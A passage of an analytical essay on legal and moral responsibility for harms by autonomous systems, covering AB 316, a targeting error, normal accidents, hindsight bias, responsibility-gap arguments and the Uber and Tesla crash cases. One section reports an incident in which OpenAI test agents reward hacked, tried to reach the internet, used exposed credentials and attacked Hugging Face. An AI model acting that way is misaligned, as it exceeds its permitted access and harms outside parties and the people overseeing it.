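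The law was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of anyone winning with this defence. Its main example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

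Business groups worried that the bill would stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. In September 2025 the California Legislature amended it to clarify which defences remained. The final version lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

AB 316 therefore removes less of the excuse than it might seem to. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the operator cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided to do it, but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to find a powerful access token in an unrelated file. This limit seems sensible because the permitted argument is about what people could have known, which the customer can challenge with evidence. The customer could ask, for example, whether the operator had read about earlier deletions by other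 companies' agents.

### Reasonable mistakes in war

The law of war allows for mistakes, but it requires commanders to do everything feasible, given their time and resources, to verify that a target is military. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, explains that the United States treats an attack as lawful if those responsible reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful, so a sincere but careless belief is not enough.

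The claim that nobody knew the building was a school has a different effect on each possible charge:

| Charge | What an accuser has to show | Effect of "nobody knew it was a school" |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to take precautions | That planners did not do everything feasible to check | Weak defence, because the question is why they did not know |
| War crime of attacking civilian objects | Intent and knowledge | Strong defence, if it is true |
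| Dereliction of duty under US military law | That a service member neglected a duty they knew of or should have known of | Weak defence for anyone whose job was to keep the record current |

Just Security finds it difficult to see how planners could have met the first standard when they used a record that was years out of date, for a fixed site whose change of use was visible in ordinary satellite images. It doubts that the known facts would support a war crimes prosecution, and considers dereliction of duty the more realistic charge. (The UN mission took a harsher view in September.)

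The strike could have been foreseen, even if the preliminary inquiry is right that nobody foresaw it. The organisation had the analyst's 2019 note, although the officer who prepared the coordinates may never have seen it.

The general kind of error was also familiar. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners reportedly relied on an outdated map. A planner could not have said which of the military's old records would cause the next such mistake, but could have expected that one of them would. Suppose that one record in a thousand is wrong in a way that would send a missile into a civilian building. Any given record is almost certainly right. Among 1,000 targets, though, roughly the number that the United States struck on the first day of the war, the chance that at least one record is wrong is

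1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%.

The Pentagon could reply that it could not feasibly recheck every record at that speed. That may excuse an officer who had minutes for each target, but it is a much weaker excuse for the Pentagon, which had cut the staff who checked for civilian sites and had years before the war to re-examine a fixed base.

### "A rare and unexpected confluence of events"

OpenAI used this phrase in its technical report to describe the Hugging Face attack. The three events were a test containing impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goal. The phrase suggests bad luck, though OpenAI did not use it to deny responsibility.

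OpenAI's own figures show that the three events were closely connected, so bad luck is a poor description of them. If they had been unrelated and each had a one-in-ten chance, all three would have coincided only once in a thousand times. But the tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test (198 of 898) and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A persistent agent with an impossible task looks for another way to finish it, so the first two events made the third much more likely.

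OpenAI was also responsible for two of the three. It had trained its research model to be persistent, and it let some agents work far longer on a task than its commercial products allow, to measure the limits of their ability. METR's president told a Senate hearing that the test involved about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Among that many agents, behaviour with a one-in-a-thousand chance per agent should occur about ten times.

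The general kind of misbehaviour was also well known. According to OpenAI, *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score, is a long-standing problem that affects all current frontier models. On 8 May an agent facing an impossible task tried to break through to the internet. On 26 May, six weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, other agents found credentials that belonged to the company's users and had been left exposed online, and used them to create a repository on its site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the attack, and the staff who noticed agents on the internet at about that time may not have known about the credentials.

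Nobody at OpenAI could reasonably have predicted the exact attack, which used previously undiscovered software flaws. But after the alert of 27 June, OpenAI could have foreseen that the agents might break into a system outside the test, even if most of its leaders did not. Pausing the test for a few days would have caused little disruption, so even a small risk would have justified it, just as a small risk justified precautions with the oil in Sydney.

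### Normal accidents

The best theoretical support for the excuse comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. These systems are *interactively complex*, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare.

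His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Valves in a backup cooling system were closed when they should have been open. Another valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had shut. Operators thought the reactor had too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but the operators could not see how the faults were interacting until it was too late.

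Testing cannot remove this problem because there are too many possible combinations of failures to check. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures, which a determined team might check, but 161,700 possible combinations of three. Extra safeguards help against known failures but also add parts, which create new combinations. A group of AI agents that share tools, write their own code and message one another has far more possible interactions than a power plant. On Perrow's account, an investigator can always find the combination afterwards, and it would be unfair to blame engineers for not finding it first.

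The two cases fit this theory only partly. Agents' interactions are complex, but OpenAI's system was not tightly coupled in the weeks before the attack, because staff had ten days between finding the message board and restarting the tests. The Minab record stayed wrong for about a decade. Perrow himself thought that the accidents his theory describes were uncommon and that most accidents had simpler causes. He also did not conclude that nobody was responsible for them. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power, because people could decide not to build a system whose accidents they could not prevent. His theory therefore shifts some blame from operators to whoever chose to run the system.

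### Judging after the fact

The excuse gets further support from experiments on *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Fischhoff asked other participants who had been told the outcome to answer as if they did not know it, and they still could not ignore it.

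Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the same effect on legal judgements in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Participants read about a city that could pay someone to operate a drawbridge throughout the winter to stop debris from collecting against it and causing a flood. The precaution was worthwhile only if the chance of a flood was more than 10%. One group had to decide in advance, and 24% of them thought the city should pay. Another group saw essentially the same evidence about the risk but also learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. Warning a third group about hindsight made no significant difference.

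An organisation that makes a reasonable decision can expect many people to call it negligent if the result is bad. The warnings at OpenAI and in the Minab files probably look clearer now than they did at the time, partly because investigators searched for them among thousands of messages that proved unimportant. To judge the on-call staff at OpenAI fairly, one would need to know how many similar alerts they had seen and how many had been harmless.

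An inquiry can reduce hindsight bias by not telling its reviewers the outcome. OpenAI could give outside security engineers the alert of 27 June mixed with 50 others, without revealing what followed any of them, and ask which tests they would have stopped. If nearly all of them would have stopped the 27 June test, hindsight could not explain their judgment. If few would have stopped it, the staff would have a good defence, though OpenAI might still need to explain why it had left them to decide without better rules.

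### When unpredictability is the known risk

Hindsight bias is much less of a problem if the risk was obvious beforehand. AI developers have said for years that they cannot fully predict what their models will do. A company that knows this and still connects a model to powerful tools has foreseen a risk, even though it cannot say what accident will happen. The lamp in Edinburgh also behaved unpredictably, and the Post Office was still held liable for leaving it unattended.

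This reply goes too far if "the AI might do something unexpected" counts as foreseeing a harm, because every AI accident would then be foreseeable and foreseeability would no longer distinguish careful companies from careless ones. The description of the risk has to be specific enough to suggest a precaution, without including details that only the accident revealed. "The model may misbehave" is too vague. "Old target records may list buildings that are now civilian" is specific enough, because planners can respond by checking old records. So is "agents in a hacking test may attack systems outside it", because testers can improve isolation and have someone ready to stop the test.

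Sometimes a company takes every reasonable precaution and its agent still causes harm. Nobody may have been careless, but somebody still has to bear the loss. For activities such as blasting with explosives, American law makes whoever does the blasting pay for the damage, however careful they were. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues for treating advanced AI the same way because no one can completely remove the risk it poses to digital infrastructure. Under such a rule, an AI system's unpredictability would be a reason to make the company pay for the harm.

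People who agree on little else support the idea. According to Liu, the law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure someone or damage critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley said, "if you break it, you pay for it." *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability rules in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want them back, while a leading centre-right member says the AI Act is enough. One of the Greens wants the rules to cover testing and development, which would matter for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible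 for it.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source development and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers. Strict liability would also do nothing to make an organisation admit what it knew, because a court could find it liable without establishing that.

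The law remains unsettled. On 29 September 2026 a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It is seeking a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the case has no merit. Parts of the law apply only to people who act "knowingly", so the case may test whether a company acts knowingly when its agents do something it was unaware of. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

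Any rule that excuses people for what they did not know gives them a reason not to find out. A company that never reviews its agents' transcripts will have fewer warnings on file when someone sues it. Tests based on what a careful company would have discovered reduce this advantage, and Europe's directive sets a stricter test based on what anyone could have discovered. Publishing incidents has a similar effect, because it makes later ones harder to call unforeseeable. For example, OpenAI's announcement on 21 July 2026 made it much harder for any developer to argue that it had no reason to expect agents in a sealed test to break into another company.

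## Responsibility when the system acted on its own

If a well-trained dog with no history of aggression snaps a sound lead and bites a jogger, few people would blame the owner, who took reasonable care. In many American states she would still have to pay the jogger's medical bills, because the law there makes owners strictly liable for bites. She should also tell him what happened and whether the dog is vaccinated, and make sure it doesn't bite anyone else.

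"Responsibility" can mean four separate things. *Blame* is a moral judgement that someone acted badly. *Legal liability* means that a court can make someone pay or punish them. The *duty to explain* is a duty to tell the people affected what happened and why. The *duty to repair* is a duty to compensate them and correct whatever caused the harm. Philosophers who believe that autonomous machines create a responsibility gap have shown, at most, that sometimes nobody deserves blame. Even if they are right, an organisation can still be legally liable and have duties to explain and repair.

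### The argument for a gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the problem its name. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They have to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. Somebody has this control over an ordinary machine. The operator can rely on the manual, and if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.
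3. A machine that learns can change its own rules while people are using it, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the things it does.

A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias contrasts this with a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, then runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer didn't program the dog to gallop, and the parents only switched the toy on.

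Another of Matthias's examples is a self-learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor and makes him miss an important meeting. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". It seems much closer to the main point. A company that can't predict how its robot dog will run, or control a particular collision, can still do a good deal to reduce the risk of injury by limiting the dog's speed, padding its corners or telling parents to keep it away from toddlers.

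Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned. It might have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument has five steps:

1. An army can fight justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths it causes.
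2. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if it has learned to make choices they could not predict.
3. The commander isn't responsible, because the weapon chose its own target and her orders did not determine the choice.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine can't suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

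This conclusion does little to help an organisation escape blame, because Sparrow thought the organisation should not have used the weapon at all. He also thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no new problem, because a commander who used one was responsible in the same way as a commander who fired long-range artillery. But he believed a version of the problem could arise even when a person approves every attack, if that person relies on an AI system to identify the target. This could apply to Maven, the US military's targeting system.

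Sparrow compares advanced weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but don't understand them well enough to deserve punishment. The comparison may weaken his argument. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The judges could hold him responsible for that without deciding who was to blame for each thing the children did. A commander could similarly deserve blame for sending out a weapon that nobody can control.

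### Replies to the argument

Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that a commander has control over the harm an autonomous weapon causes, even though she doesn't pick each target, because the harm depends on her decision whether to deploy it. This is convincing if she knows the risks. If her superiors told her the weapon was reliable, most of the blame should move to whoever tested and approved it.

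Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that a machine can't make real decisions without being responsible for them. In his view, either the weapon is a genuine agent and is responsible for what it does, or it is a product of many people's decisions and those people are responsible. Simpson and Müller (2016) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that the crucial question is whether such weapons distribute risk fairly, not who is responsible. A weapon that put civilians in less danger than human soldiers do might pass this test even if nobody were to blame for a particular death.

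Other philosophers doubt that the gap exists or that it matters. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), distinguishes several forms of responsibility and argues that people keep at least some of them when a machine acts unpredictably. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks believers in the gap to specify when it occurs without implying that ordinary tools also create one. He also asks why a gap would be bad. If lightning brings down a carefully built crane, for example, the builder's insurer can compensate the people it injures, and engineers can improve the next crane, even if no one is to blame.

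Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know why someone died, who was responsible and what their reasons were. An organisation that used an autonomous machine can still explain why it used the machine, how it tested it and what warnings it had. The families in Minab lack an official American explanation because the Pentagon has not released its report, not because no one could give them one.

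War crimes generally require someone to have acted wilfully, so an autonomous weapon could kill civilians without anyone committing a war crime. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by such weapons, so that victims could be compensated without finding a culprit. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. A state that hit a school by an honest and reasonable mistake would then have to compensate the families, whereas condolence payments are voluntary.

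Crootof's broader scheme would avoid some difficult questions of evidence. When a US strike killed the Iraqi student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the military said it had no way of knowing whether AI had helped choose the target. Under the scheme, his family would have the same claim either way, but they would still need to show who carried out the strike. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and a rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war.

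### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame they don't deserve, which protects the technology and its maker. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft and did not recover. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at this kind of flying.

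Attempts to close a responsibility gap can create a moral crumple zone. Sparrow warned that making commanders responsible by default could mean punishing them for things they could not control. Investigators can check whether an operator has become a crumple zone by asking whether an attentive person with the same information would have had time to prevent the harm. It also matters whether the organisation had given operators a job that people can realistically do for hours.

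### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise jaywalkers.

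Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, even to soften the impact, and relied on the operator to step in. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes, along with the company's failure to address *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car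 Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's committee on self-driving vehicles had met only twice and that officials had collected no safety information from the companies.

Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they would not charge Uber, eight months before the NTSB identified Vasquez's inattention as the main cause, although Fox News reports that the decision came after the finding. In September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers had argued that she was looking at Uber's messaging app for employees while a television programme played on her own phone, and that Uber should share the blame.

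Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so she had much more control than someone who gets a second's warning. But it also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars a few months before the crash, leaving one person to watch a car drive itself around the same route. A more conscientious operator might well have looked away eventually too.

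There was no responsibility gap, because people at Uber had chosen to disable the Volvo's safety systems and rely on a single operator, and investigators had no difficulty describing these choices. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, and later let Volvo's emergency braking operate while its own system was driving. Uber therefore did something to repair the harm, and the NTSB supplied most of the explanation. Only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal punishment. Proving that she had looked at a screen for several seconds was much easier than proving that any one manager had committed a crime over months of poor planning.

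The order of the NTSB's findings may also have encouraged people to blame her. The NTSB does not assign blame, but it named her as the "probable cause" and listed her employer among the contributing causes, so readers could easily conclude that it thought she was mainly at fault. After the Washington collision, by contrast, the NTSB listed the FAA's decisions first and the helicopter crew's error later.

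### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

George McGee, whose Tesla killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Key Largo in 2019, was also looking for his phone instead of watching the road. Tesla has generally blamed drivers in such cases. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this defence succeeded in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. But Benavides Leon was a bystander who had not chosen to rely on Autopilot.

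The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, and that the car needed three features it lacked:

- *geofencing*, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that kind of road;
- a camera to check that he was watching the road;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

Tesla (2025), in a motion to overturn the verdict, argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the product was made, and Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written in support of Tesla, adds that braking for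 obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop suddenly for imaginary dangers and get hit from behind.

Tesla's objection to the braking claim is fairly strong, because it says no other car in the world could brake this way in 2019. Its complaint that the plaintiffs' experts never identified a car with all three features is weaker, because Cadillac had sold a car with two of them since 2017. Cadillac's Super Cruise system worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to monitor the driver's attention. This suggests that Tesla could have built both features, though they might not have saved Benavides Leon, since McGee might have driven just as badly without Autopilot.

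In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation for Dillon Angulo, who survived, and Benavides Leon's family at about $129 million, of which Tesla must pay only its share, about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with Angulo and the family, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

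Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive damages award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't follow, because the jury's percentages of responsibility compare the two parties' contributions to the crash, whereas punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved. A company could be 33% responsible for a crash and still have acted recklessly.

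Tesla has a better argument against punitive damages. Florida allows them against a manufacturer only for a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court had ruled them out in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, on evidence that Tesla considers essentially the same.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. They want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. If the court based the limit on the full $129 million in compensation instead, it would be $387 million and the punitive award could stand.

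| Possible result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court upholds the verdict | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| It limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| It limits them to the same amount as Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| It rejects punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
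| It rules that Tesla isn't liable | None | None | None |

The court could also order a new trial, but it does not seem to have ruled as of early December 2026. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the missing crash data. Before the trial, she had taken a much milder view.

McGee was hardly a moral crumple zone, because he could have prevented the crash just by looking up. But he can deserve most of the blame without deserving all of it. Dividing the fault let the jury hold him responsible and still require Tesla to answer for where it let people use Autopilot and how it checked their attention. No formula produced the 33% figure, and another jury might have chosen 10% or 50%.

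### How people divide blame between humans and machines

Experiments give some idea of how juries and the public are likely to assign blame. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants mostly blamed the one at fault. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards the makers of faulty cars.

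Peng Liu and Yong Du found a bias in the other direction in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022). In four experiments with 1,045 people in total, participants judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human driver caused an equivalent one. They put more blame on the automation and its creators, and thought the victim deserved more compensation.

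The two results can both be right, because Liu and Du compared crashes with a single cause, whereas participants in Awad's study blamed machines less only when the human had also made a mistake. In the Uber and Tesla crashes, both the human and the machine made mistakes. The Benavides jury put most of the fault on the driver, as Awad's results would suggest, but its award of $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla is not obviously lenient.

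Other experiments have tested whether describing a machine as an agent changes who gets the blame. In *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo asked some participants to imagine an AI system with a human-like mind, including details such as a name, an age and a hobby. These participants blamed the AI more for the harm it caused. They blamed the company less when they had to divide the blame among everyone involved, but not when they rated each party separately.

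The wording may also affect a system's users and its builders differently. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues described the AI behind an artwork as either a tool or an agent. Calling it an agent moved responsibility away from the artist who used it and towards the technologist who built it. If this also holds for accidents, a business whose agent deletes a customer's data might gain from saying the agent acted on its own, but the company that developed the agent might not.

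A human-like machine can also attract less blame. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Adam Waytz and colleagues put 100 people in a driving simulator and staged a crash that was another driver's fault. People whose self-driving car had a name and a voice blamed it less than people whose car drove itself the same way but had neither, perhaps because they trusted it more.

There is little evidence that the phrase "went rogue" protects an AI company, because none of these experiments tested it and all of them used invented or simulated events. Joo's results suggest that the phrase could help a company when people think of blame as a fixed amount to share out, as they might well do when reading a news story about an AI agent that escaped. A jury also divides a fixed amount, since its percentages must add up to 100, but it can't normally assign any of them to the software, because software isn't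 a legal person. Under California's AB 316, a company can't use the software's autonomy as a defence either.
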